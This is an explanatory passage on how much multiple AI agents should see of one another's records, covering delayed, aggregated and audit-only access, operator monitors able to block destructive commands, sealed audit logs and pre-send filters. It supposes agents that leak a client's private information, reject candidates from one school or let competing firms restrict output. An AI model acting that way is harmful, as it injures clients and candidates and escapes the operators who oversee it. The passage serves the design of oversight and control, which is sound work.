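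| Delayed | Entries after a set time or event | Agents that vote on job candidates | Too late to stop immediate harm |
| Aggregated | Totals or averages | Production planners at five competing firms | Hides which agent broke a norm |
| Audit-only | A sealed record, opened for a dispute or a random check | Agents negotiating for a client and a vendor | Cannot prevent a leak |

Agents with access to a customer database can destroy records in seconds, so the operator's monitor must be able to block their commands. Only the monitor needs to read everything. The other agents need to see their colleagues' assignments, messages and file changes, but not customers' details.

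The agents on the hiring team can share facts immediately but see each other's votes only after casting their own. The operator can still watch throughout for problems, such as an agent that rejects every candidate from one school.

For the production planners, aggregation hides each firm's output only if there are enough firms. If two firms make 148 units in total, a firm that made 74 can work out that its rival also made 74. With five firms, it learns only the combined output of the other four. A regulator would still need the separate figures to identify which firms were restricting output.

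The negotiators can keep their documents and instructions in sealed records that neither side can alter. After a dispute, an auditor could open both records and find, for example, that the vendor's agent had revealed something it should have kept private. Random audits would give agents some reason to behave well even when nobody complains. The auditor must be independent of both sides, because a dishonest host could misuse its access, as the host did in the simulated town. An audit cannot undo a disclosure, so the vendor also needs a filter that checks messages before they are sent.

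If an operator is unsure how much agents should see of one another's records, starting with less access makes sense, because the operator can open a sealed record later but cannot take back information that a competitor has already used.
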